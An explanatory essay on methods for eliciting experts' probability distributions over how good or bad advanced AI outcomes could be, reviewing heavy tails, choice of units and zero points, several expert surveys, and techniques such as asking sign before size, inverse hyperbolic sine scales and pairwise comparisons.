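# Eliciting probability distributions over the value of AI outcomes, from very bad to very good

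## Why the value of AI futures is hard to put into a distribution

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for turning an expert's beliefs into probabilities. Risk analysts use it when there are too few records to estimate a frequency. The transition to advanced AI is an extreme case, because there are no past cases to count. The people who study it disagree about whether it will go well or badly, and their estimates of how much is at stake sometimes differ by factors of thousands or more. Elicitation can't settle these disagreements, but it can make them precise enough for someone to check, weight and combine the experts' answers.

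The net value of what advanced AI brings about has both a sign, positive or negative, and a magnitude. Public debate mostly uses a single number, "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Officials deciding whether to slow AI development also need some idea of how good things would be without such a catastrophe, how bad lesser disasters would be, and how the probability is spread over the whole range.

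### What a single probability leaves out

A probability distribution describes how likely different values are. Percentiles are one way to summarize it. The 90th percentile is the value below which 90% of the probability lies, and the 50th is the median. Another summary is the mean, which is the sum of all values, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose an expert gives a 99% chance to an outcome worth 10 and a 1% chance to an outcome worth 10,000, in whatever unit. The median and nearly every other percentile are 10, but the mean is 9.9 + 100 = 109.9, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the unlikely outcome. If the unlikely outcome is instead worth −10,000, the median is still 10 and the expert thinks a good result is 99% likely, but the mean is 9.9 − 100 = −90.1. The expert would answer "yes" in both cases if asked only whether things would probably go well.

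Traders also have to separate how likely an outcome is from how large its effect would be. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets that it will fall. His prediction and his bet are consistent because a fall, though less likely, could be enormous.

The gap between probability and payoff is widest when a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks so slowly that they can dominate the mean. Under a bell curve, the average loss among those exceeding a threshold K gets proportionally closer to K as K grows, so K times the chance of exceeding it is a fair estimate of what those losses contribute to the mean. Under a power law, where the chance of exceeding K is proportional to K^−α, the average loss beyond K is α/(α − 1) times K, however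 large K is. With α = 1.15, a value Taleb uses for illustration, that is nearly eight times K. (If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, which is a problem for the treatment of tails.) Under a power law, then, a probability of disaster doesn't refer to a disaster of any typical size.

The probability of a bad outcome and its severity can move in opposite directions. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes how fattening the tails of a distribution makes outcomes more than one standard deviation from the mean less likely but more consequential. An expert could therefore lower their p(doom) and consistently become more worried, because they now expect the bad outcomes to be worse.

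### Sign, size and outcomes nobody can check

A full distribution would be better than a point estimate, but it is hard to get. Experts disagree about whether the outcome would be good or bad, its possible size spans many orders of magnitude, and people may never observe its actual value or agree on what it was.

People can agree on a detailed picture of the future and still disagree about whether it is better than nothing, so the dispute about sign is not only about optimism and pessimism. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays for the research group Forethought written partly with Fin Moorhouse, gives several examples. One is a future full of happy but very short-lived digital beings. It could be splendid on the total view in population ethics, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, but worse than extinction on critical-level views, which count a life as a gain only if its wellbeing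 passes some positive threshold. Another is the settlement of other star systems, which would be a catastrophe under any conditions on some suffering-focused views.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity could in principle affect 20 billion galaxies. If value is proportional to the resources put to good use, an ideal civilization that filled the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Differences in how long the future lasts also widen the range. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* defines the value of the future as the area under a curve of humanity's value at each moment, so a future that lasts a thousand times longer at the same level is worth a thousand times more.

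The spread is wide even if we leave galaxies out. In a toy model from the Forethought essays, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors (happiness, freedom, diversity and so on), each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the mean is about 0.03, the median is below 0.01, and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. An expert with quite mild views about every factor could still have to report a very skewed distribution.

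Forecasts of value are also hard to check. Forecasters are usually tested on calibration, the agreement between their stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a weather forecaster announces a 30% chance. Testing this requires known outcomes. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organization RAND, find that the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate on. They mostly study when advanced AI will arrive, and an arrival date is much easier to check than the value of an outcome. If AI kills everyone, no one will be left to score the forecast. If it doesn't, the survivors may misjudge their own situation. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the wrongness of slavery and rigid social rank often wasn't obvious at the time,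 even to the victims. They add that today's world already counts as a moral catastrophe on religious, pro-life, cosmopolitan, environmentalist and socialist views, for incompatible reasons. If people can't agree on the value of the present, which they can inspect, a future panel is unlikely to settle on a figure for 2100.

### The unit and the zero point

A distribution over value needs a unit, and "value" doesn't come with one. An analyst might count deaths, dollars, life satisfaction or a share of the best achievable future. This choice determines which outcome counts as zero and how far values can extend in either direction, so it fixes much of the distribution before any expert gives an estimate. For example, a distribution on a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10 can't have a heavy tail, because no answer can be higher than 10, and the scale has no obvious way to score people who have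 died.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the remaining life-years of people now alive. He assumes an average of 40 years each without superintelligence, and about 1,400 with it if medicine can hold everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x is below about 97%. If the gain is only 20 extra years, the limit drops to one in three. The count leaves out future generations, so extinction is never a loss of more than about 40 years per living person. Bostrom also adds discounting and diminishing returns to extra years, both of which can make waiting more attractive. In an online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view.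 He thinks it may be one component of a better view, and worth studying on its own.

Measuring value in dollars doesn't remove the problem, because two ways of pricing the same event can give very different totals. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, prices human extinction in two ways. The first multiplies $5 million per life by the roughly six billion people then alive, which gives $30 quadrillion. The second multiplies $129,000 per year of life by the population and by the number of years the Earth has left. Assuming 500 million years, the second total is about 13 million times larger.

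Economists often prefer to measure value by the utility of consumption, but the results then depend heavily on the shape of the utility function. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) weighs faster growth from AI against the risk of extinction. It finds that with logarithmic utility, large consumption gains can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or more, utility has a ceiling, and the models justify only small risks of extinction.

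The choice of zero point matters as much as the shape of the utility curve. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same family of functions and sets utility to zero at a consumption level of 1. With a coefficient of 2, utility is then 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption, and extinction yields zero. If people today consume 10 times the level at which life is no better than extinction, their utility is 0.9. Unlimited abundance would raise it only to 1, so a planner comparing those two states should accept at most a 10% risk of extinction to get there. If people instead consume 100 times that level, their utility is 0.99 and the tolerable risk drops to 1%. The two cases differ only in the judgement of how poor someone would have to be for life to be no better than extinction, and the forecast about AI is the same in both. *The Economics of p(doom)* also flags an easily missed assumption in such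 models, that an individual's trade-off between consumption now and later should govern humanity's willingness to risk its existence.

Forethought has probably made the most careful attempt to build a unit for the value of the whole future. It assigns 0 to extinction and 1 to a "best feasible future". To value some other future, one asks a person which gamble between these two would be exactly as good as having that future for certain. If the answer is a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of extinction, that future is worth 0.3. The method needs two fixed points because preferences over gambles don't determine the zero or the size of the unit, both of which have to be chosen, as they are for the Celsius scale.

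MacAskill and Moorhouse define the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so measuring value as a fraction of that future already depends on a probability distribution. Two experts who both answer "0.1" may mean different amounts if they have different ideas of what is achievable. MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid this problem by appealing to a distribution much better informed than anyone's today, which is reasonable in philosophy but of little help to someone interviewing experts.

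Moral views differ on how to value everything between and below the fixed points. The essay compares three such views. The "common-sense utopia" in the table is a future with a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people alive at any time, all within our solar system.

| Moral view | Worst future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value has no bounds | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
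| Value bounded above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Value bounded above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Someone unsure which view is right might average each column of the table. Consider a cautious option (5% best future, 90% common-sense utopia, 5% extinction) and a bold one (70% best future, 20% extinction, 10% dystopia). With equal weight on each view, and counting dystopia as the worst feasible future, the cautious option scores about 0.53 and the bold one about −333, nearly all of it from a single cell. But as the essay stresses, the choice to set the distance from extinction to the best future equal on every view was arbitrary. If one instead equalizes how much the stakes vary on each view, the two options score close together. If one matches the views pair by pair, on the judgements they seem to share, the bold option scores well above the cautious one.

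The scale's zero point is no easier to fix than its top. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell note in a supplement that an AI which wipes out humanity and fills space with worthless structures seems to produce an outcome of zero value, but that the outcome is very negative if alien civilizations would otherwise have put those resources to good use. They suggest moving the baseline to keep this outcome near zero. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a commentary on the essays, calls the product-of-factors model a major mistake, because factors that run from 0 to 1 can never produce a future of negative value. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* worries that readers will think a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one is barren, when it could be vastly better than the world today.

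### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

The table also shows that two people can agree on every forecast and report very different expected values. Given the cautious option's probabilities, someone who thinks value has no bounds computes a mean of about 0.05, while someone who accepts either bounded view computes 0.77, fifteen times as much. More evidence about AI would not resolve their disagreement about value. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. A reader can likewise share that reaction without disputing any of Bostrom's numbers, by counting the generations that his unit leaves out.

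Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about empirical facts, theoretical models or values. Two officials who accept the same forecasts may still choose differently if their values differ. But not every dispute is about values. According to the same study, colleagues who share a background and a body of evidence often disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The obvious way to separate forecasts from values is to elicit probabilities first, for outcomes described in plain physical and social terms, and then a value for each outcome.

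That separation is worth attempting, though it will be imperfect. Whether a digital mind can suffer, for example, is partly a question of fact, and the answer determines what the outcome is. People also don't reliably keep the two apart. They overestimate deaths from botulism when psychologists ask about them, and Taleb suspects that they are letting the severity of the event influence their estimate of its probability. An expert with a high p(doom) may be doing something similar.

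### The case against probabilities

Some risk analysts would say that probability is the wrong language for this subject. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) starts from the difference between randomness and ignorance. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might sensibly put the probability of rolling a star at one in three. But you have positive evidence for a star on only one of the six sides, and as many as four could have one. Lohn calls the 1/6 the Belief in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, and the 4/6 its Plausibility, meaning what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. He argues that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance, which a single probability hides.

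Describing an expert's state of mind then takes three numbers that sum to one: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The probability depends only on the ratio between the two certainties, so very different triplets can give the same probability. Lohn applies this to an earlier study in which a group of AI skeptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. The skeptics could hold the triplet (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) and the concerned group (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998). These triplets reproduce the 250-fold gap even though both groups see equally strong evidence for catastrophe. The groups would differ over the evidence against it and over how much they don't know. Nobody asked the groups for their triplets, so this is only a possibility, and Lohn thinks their stated arguments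 point to different levels of Belief. Anyone trying to reconcile the groups would still want to know their triplets first.

Asking for a full distribution would not satisfy him either. He thinks distributions impose structure that the evidence rarely justifies, such as a Gaussian shape or the requirement that the weights on all the outcomes anyone has thought of sum to one.

The standard reply is that decisions imply weights whether or not anyone writes them down. A safeguard that costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100 is worth buying if the probability of that loss is above 1%. The concerned group's triplet gives a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 99.85%. Because 1% lies between them, the triplet alone doesn't settle whether to buy the safeguard, but the official who decides will still act as if the probability were on one side of 1%. This reply draws on the statistician Bruno de Finetti's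 idea, summarized by Taleb, that a belief amounts to the price at which a person would equally buy or sell a bet, and that a person with inconsistent prices is open to a set of bets that loses for certain. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper with Lohn among its co-authors, describes the same difficulty for people who use risk research. It reports that most work on catastrophic AI risk offers scenarios without probabilities and is hard to use for ranking safeguards, setting thresholds or judging trade-offs.

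The reply is right about choice, but a decision reveals only whether someone's probability is above or below a threshold. That threshold depends on the size of the loss, so the decision also reflects the person's values. An official who refuses the safeguard may think the catastrophe is unlikely, or may think the loss would be less than 100. And the need for a weight doesn't show that any expert has a well-founded one. Sarma and colleagues observe that defense planners prepare for plausible and consequential contingencies without waiting for agreement on the odds. The planners still have to divide a budget among those contingencies, however.

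Lohn's tools can give very different results depending on how experts' judgments are combined. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and assign the rest to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives catastrophe a Plausibility of about 4% and another gives 32%, because the rules treat conflict between experts differently. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming and that probability may turn out to be the best tool. His triplets also describe a single yes-or-no event, so they leave out how large the catastrophe is and everything good that might happen instead, which was the original complaint against p(doom).

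He wants policymakers to keep asking for the probability, and to ask separately how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. An interviewer collecting percentiles can do the same for each tail by asking what evidence there is for and against a value that extreme.

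## Asking about sign and size

Percentiles are harder to give for the value of advanced AI than for a temperature or an arrival date, because the value can be positive or negative and its size may span many orders of magnitude. An expert who draws the distribution on an ordinary number line has to squeeze nearly every familiar outcome into a sliver around zero. Researchers have therefore mostly asked easier questions, and the answers tend to lack the size, the sign, or the connection between the two.

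### Labelled categories

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. It asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five descriptions of the overall long-run impact on humanity. The best was "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as an example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example. Between them were "on balance good", "on balance bad" and a roughly neutral option.

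Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The median probability was 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one. The mean for an extremely bad outcome was higher, at 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. About 64% gave some probability to each extreme, and nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad one. A yes-or-no question would not have captured these probabilities. The labels are also easy to reuse in later surveys, so AI Impacts could show that the median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023, while the median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5%.

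But nobody can compute a mean from these answers, because the labels have no numerical values. For example, an expert might give the five categories, from best to worst, probabilities of 10%, 35%, 30%, 20% and 5%. If the categories are worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100, the mean is 10 + 3.5 + 0 − 2 − 5 = 6.5. If "extremely bad" is worth −1,000 instead, the mean is −38.5. With the other values fixed, the mean becomes negative once an extremely bad outcome is more than 2.3 times as bad as an extremely good one is good. Readers of the survey have to make that comparison themselves, and they may not share the expert's view of it.

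A single label can also cover very different outcomes. "Rapid growth in human flourishing" could describe a few good decades or the settlement of the galaxy. A future worse than extinction has to go in the same category as extinction. Respondents probably disagree about where "on balance good" ends and "extremely good" begins, so two people with the same beliefs might give different probabilities.

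Grace and colleagues also asked each participant one of three more direct questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The medians were 5% or 10%, close to the answers for the "extremely bad" category, which suggests that most of the extremely bad outcomes people had in mind were of this kind. However, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave these narrower events at least a 10% chance, compared with 38% for the broad category. One would expect people to give the broad category more probability, since it also covers other disasters and assumes that very capable machines arrive.

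Another part of the same survey used a label that mixes probability with size. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a respondent may have found a scenario especially likely, especially disastrous, or both, and we can't tell which from the answers.

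### Bins with thresholds

One remedy is to give each category a numerical threshold. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, using a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. From September to November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI, each rating only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organizations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

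The full scale described ten kinds of harm. Three of them give an idea of how it worked:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
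| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for cyberattacks and weapons (21.0%). With pragmatic mitigations, both dropped to about 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. Adding these numbers doesn't give the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, because the same event could count under several risks.

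Because the bins have edges, an analyst can put limits on the mean, at least for money. The limits are wide, which is easy to overlook because Saeri and colleagues number the levels from 1 to 5 and summarize each risk by its average level. Most of the financial levels span a factor of 100, so averaging the level numbers is closer to averaging the logarithms of the losses than to averaging the losses themselves. Suppose one expert is sure that a risk will cause severe harm, while another assigns 50% to substantial harm and 50% to catastrophic harm. Both have an average level of 4. In dollars, the first expert expects a loss of at most $10 billion. The second expects at least $50 billion, and about $5 trillion if a catastrophic loss means $10 trillion.

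The top bin is open-ended, so the second expert's mean has no upper limit. An event that kills two million people and one that kills everybody fall in the same bin. Saeri and colleagues use for comparison an earlier forecasting tournament that set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 800 million deaths. Its participants put the chance of one by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Different people took part, so the threshold doesn't explain the whole gap, but the comparison shows how little we can learn about the worst cases from a probability of "over a million deaths".

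The scale also has a gap between its severe and catastrophic bins. In pilot tests, the catastrophic bin started at $10 billion, but some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion. They left the severe bin unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion now falls in no bin. The columns don't match well either. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the harm of a permanent authoritarian regime may be closer to that of 100 million deaths than one million. And if a million deaths and $100 billion mark the same level of harm, each life is worth $100,000, one-fiftieth of the $5 million that the legal study of the particle collider used.

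The study covers only harms, which is appropriate for a survey of risks. A researcher could extend the format to benefits by adding five mirror-image bins. They would then need to ask how extreme the values in the outermost bins could be, since those bins would probably contribute most of the mean.

### Size without sign

A researcher can also ask about the size of the effect without asking about its sign. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has done this twice. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts took part in the first three surveys, or waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters, generalists who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments, answered the same questions,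 as did about 1,400 members of the American public. Experts can earn $2,000 for a full year, and there are prizes for accuracy and for good written reasons.

Panels like this attract people who already care about the subject. About 28% of the expert respondents had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people work on AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues found that giving this group less weight did not meaningfully change the results. They also gave more weight to employees of leading AI labs, who made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents.

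For most continuous quantities, LEAP asks forecasters for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. With these, the total variance can be split into within-forecaster variance, which is the spread inside each person's own distribution, and between-forecaster variance, which is the spread of people's averages. Over all such questions in the first three waves, within-forecaster variance made up 49% of the total and between-forecaster variance made up 51%. So if the experts came to agree on their averages, about half of the variance would remain.

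LEAP asks about AI's overall importance using the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their broad effect on society. Credit cards are at Level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at Level 8 (the century), agriculture at Level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at Level 10 (the epoch). Panelists assign probabilities to the levels AI might reach by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts in Wave 8, in April and May 2026, gave an average of 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10, leaving 30% for Level 7 and below. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers. Among experts who had also answered in mid-2025, the mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

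The scale lets people who agree that AI will be enormous say so, even if they disagree about whether to welcome it. But a technology of the epoch might be a triumph or a disaster, so Wave 8 included a separate question about whether AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive or negative. About 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected it to be somewhat or very positive. The expected sign also varied by topic. Among experts, 72.7% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, and 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

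Multiplying the two answers would be a mistake. The 57.5% is a share of people, so an expert who barely leans positive counts as much as one who is certain. The questions also cover different places and periods. Even if the questions matched, the answers wouldn't show whether the good outcomes and the huge outcomes are the same ones.

Suppose each level has ten times the magnitude of the one below, as with the shaking in a real earthquake, and Level 7 and everything below it count as 1. The panel's questions compare technologies and set no such ratio. The expected magnitude is then 0.3 + 3.5 + 24 + 110 = 137.8, and Level 10 supplies 80% of it. Even if every outcome at the lower levels is good, the overall mean is negative when the chance that a Level 10 outcome is good is below about 37%. A better follow-up would be to ask for the sign at each level.

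### Harms and benefits in their own units

LEAP's next two waves asked about harms (Wave 9) and benefits (Wave 10), each in a suitable unit, rather than asking for an overall score. Panelists answered many of the questions separately for a world where AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI is only a capable assistant, and for one where progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert forecasts below come from two Forecasting Research Institute publications, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

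| Outcome | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The median expert also gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If progress is rapid, the experts saw roughly a one-in-four chance that at least four of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, up from two today. They also expected economic growth in advanced economies to reach 5% a year in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with about 2% recently. But they expected hardly any change in how people rate their own lives. The world average on a scale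 from 0 to 10 was 5.44 in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6, whatever the pace of progress.

Answers to these questions are much easier to check than answers to a question about value. The questions also keep forecasts separate from values by leaving readers to apply their own weights, but those weights may determine the answer about value.

In a comparison of the two scenarios, rapid progress looks bad if we count deaths but good if we count years of life. It raises the chance of catastrophe by 8 percentage points, and a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so expected deaths rise by at least 64 million. Preventing 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases would take about 56 years to offset that increase. If each victim of the catastrophe loses 40 years of life, the expected loss is about 2.6 billion years. Ten extra years for each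 of about 340 million Americans would add 3.4 billion, without counting any other country. Both estimates are crude, because they mix medians from separate questions and a catastrophe could kill far more than a tenth of humanity.

The forecasts also depend on the scenario. Without a specified scenario, the panel's experts put the probability of the catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). With rapid progress, their figures were 1% and 5%. To combine forecasts of the other outcomes across scenarios, an analyst needs the probability of each scenario. Murphy and colleagues report an average of 23% for rapid progress, but the blogger titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents probably misread the question.

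A list of separate outcomes also doesn't show which of them occur together. Longer lives and authoritarian government might be alternatives, or the same future might contain both, and the value of a long life could depend on which is true.

### Sign first, then size

An interviewer can elicit a single distribution over net value by asking about sign and size separately. The expert first gives the probabilities that the outcome is negative, near zero and positive. The expert then gives percentiles for the size of the loss if the outcome is negative, and for the size of the gain if it is positive. Both sizes are positive numbers, so the expert can use a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor. It is much easier to judge whether a size is closer to 10 or to 1,000 than to pick a point on a line from minus a million to plus a million.

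Writing M for the magnitude and p₊ and p₋ for the probabilities of a positive and a negative outcome, the mean is

mean = p₊E[M|+] − p₋E[M|−],

where E[M|+] is the average size of a gain, given that there is a gain, and E[M|−] is the average size of a loss, given that there is a loss. The near-zero branch drops out because it adds almost nothing.

Before asking anything, the interviewer has to fix the unit and the zero point. In this example the unit is one good year of life for everyone now alive, and zero is the world as it would have been without advanced AI. "Near zero" means a gain or loss of less than 0.1 units, or about five weeks each. An invented expert gives these answers:

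- A 25% chance that the outcome is negative, 15% that it is near zero and 60% that it is positive.
- If it is positive, a 10th percentile of 1 unit, a median of 10 and a 90th percentile of 100.
- If it is negative, a 10th percentile of 1 unit lost, a median of 30 and a 90th percentile of 900.

The expert thinks that losses could be larger than gains, perhaps because extinction would also cost the lives of future generations.

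A weighted sum of the 10th percentile (30%), the median (40%) and the 90th percentile (30%) gives a simple estimate of each branch's average. The average gain is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 34.3. The average loss is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 900 = 282.3. The overall mean is 0.6 × 34.3 − 0.25 × 282.3 = 20.6 − 70.6 = −50. The near-zero branch could change the mean by at most 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015.

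The answers also determine percentiles of the whole distribution. A tenth of the 25% negative branch lies beyond a loss of 900, so there is a 2.5% chance of a value below −900. The chance of a value below −30 is 12.5%, and the chance of one above 100 is 6%. The negative and near-zero branches together hold 40% of the probability, so the overall median is one-sixth of the way into the positive branch, somewhere between 1 and 10.

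This expert has a positive median and thinks a good outcome is more than twice as likely as a bad one, but has a mean of −50. For the mean to be positive, a good outcome would have to be more than 8.2 times as likely as a bad one. The interviewer should tell the expert this and ask whether it sounds right. An expert who is surprised may want to change a number, and some numbers affect the mean much more than others. Lowering the 90th percentile for losses from 900 to 300 would raise the mean to about −5, while doubling the median gain from 10 to 20 would raise it by only 2.4.

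The result also depends on the distribution beyond the 90th percentiles, which the expert hasn't described. A bell curve fitted to the same percentiles on the logarithmic scale gives a mean of about −224.

To give a sign to a future with longer lives but less freedom, an expert has to weigh one against the other, and may do so carelessly. The sign also depends on the expert's values and on the zero point. For example, if the zero point is a world that develops AI ten years later, an outcome that is better than having no AI at all might still count as negative. Other methods have these problems too, but with this one the interviewer has to face them at the first question, which is probably an advantage.

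### A logarithmic scale that passes through zero

Some experts may prefer to draw one curve over the whole range. An ordinary logarithmic axis can't show it, because zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm. The inverse hyperbolic sine gets around this. It places a value x at the position

asinh(x/c) = ln(x/c + √((x/c)² + 1)),

where c is a positive constant that the analyst chooses. When x is much smaller than c in magnitude, the position is close to x/c, so the axis behaves like an ordinary number line. When x is much larger than c, the position is close to ln(2x/c), and each factor of ten takes up the same distance. Negative values are a mirror image. Economists use the same function for household wealth, which can also be negative.

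The constant c sets where the axis changes from one kind of scale to the other, so it determines which values look like zero. The table shows where three gains fall on the axis for three choices of c.

| c | Gain of 1 | Gain of 10 | Gain of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.30 | 7.60 | 12.21 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 3.00 | 7.60 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 3.00 |

With c = 0.01, a gain of 1 is 43% of the way from zero to a gain of 1,000. With c = 1 it is 12% of the way, and with c = 100 it is only 0.3%, too close to zero to see. An expert with no strong opinion might spread the probability evenly along an axis from −1,000 to 1,000. That expert would unintentionally give outcomes smaller than 1 in magnitude a probability of 43%, 12% or 0.3%, depending on the value of c, which someone else chose.

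The analyst should therefore ask the expert beforehand how small an effect must be for them to stop caring about its sign, and set c near that value. It is also sensible to repeat the exercise with a different c. If the answers change a lot after being converted back to ordinary units, the expert was responding to how the scale was drawn.

The scale is meant for drawing and reading distributions, and averaging positions on it can be badly misleading. Suppose an outcome has a 60% chance of being +10 and a 40% chance of being −100. Its mean is 6 − 40 = −34. With c = 1, the average position is −0.32, which has the correct sign, but with c = 0.01 it is +0.60, which has the wrong sign. The average level in the Delphi study compresses the largest losses in a similar way. The analyst has to convert each value back to ordinary units before calculating a mean.

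Drawing a single curve lets the expert see the whole distribution at once, including any hump on either side of zero. But the expert then gives the probability of a negative outcome only indirectly, through the drawing, and this is the number people disagree about most. Asking for the sign first and then showing the expert the combined curve keeps most of the benefit of both methods.

### Comparing outcomes in pairs

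All these methods require a unit, and experts may find it hard to think in one. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, favours asking how much better one item is than another, because this is more concrete than asking what a single item is worth. Moss suggests, for example, asking specialists how much more valuable Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* is than a book by William Dembski on intelligent design. The idea dates to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. *A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics* calls such questions graded or ratio comparisons, and notes that they are harder to answer than asking which of two items is better.

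If A is worth 10 times as much as B, and B is worth 5 times as much as C, then A should be worth 50 times as much as C. The analyst therefore needs only 14 well-chosen comparisons, out of 105 possible pairs, to put 15 items on one scale. Any further comparison checks whether the expert's answers are consistent. If the expert says that A is worth 20 times as much as C, at least one of the three answers is wrong, and the analyst can ask about the discrepancy or look for the values that best fit all the answers.

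Nuño Sempere tried this on the value of research. Six researchers in the effective altruism movement each spent one to two hours comparing 15 very different research documents, using an app that showed them pairs and combined their answers into relative values. The results varied greatly between researchers, and they also varied for the same researcher when similar comparisons were presented in a different form. The researchers seem not to have had settled opinions about what the documents were worth, even though such judgments are close to their work. Six people are too few to say how common this is, but there is little reason to expect steadier ratios for whole futures, since people can't examine a future as they can a document.

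Ratios have a more basic problem for the value of AI outcomes because an item's value may be negative. Someone who thinks the intelligent design book did harm can't sensibly say how many times more valuable Darwin's is. If A is worth 10 and B is worth −2, the ratio is −5, but it is also −5 if A is worth −10 and B is worth 2, so the ratio doesn't show which is better. Two losses have a positive ratio, just like two gains. The method for finding the best-fitting values also usually uses logarithms, which negative ratios don't have.

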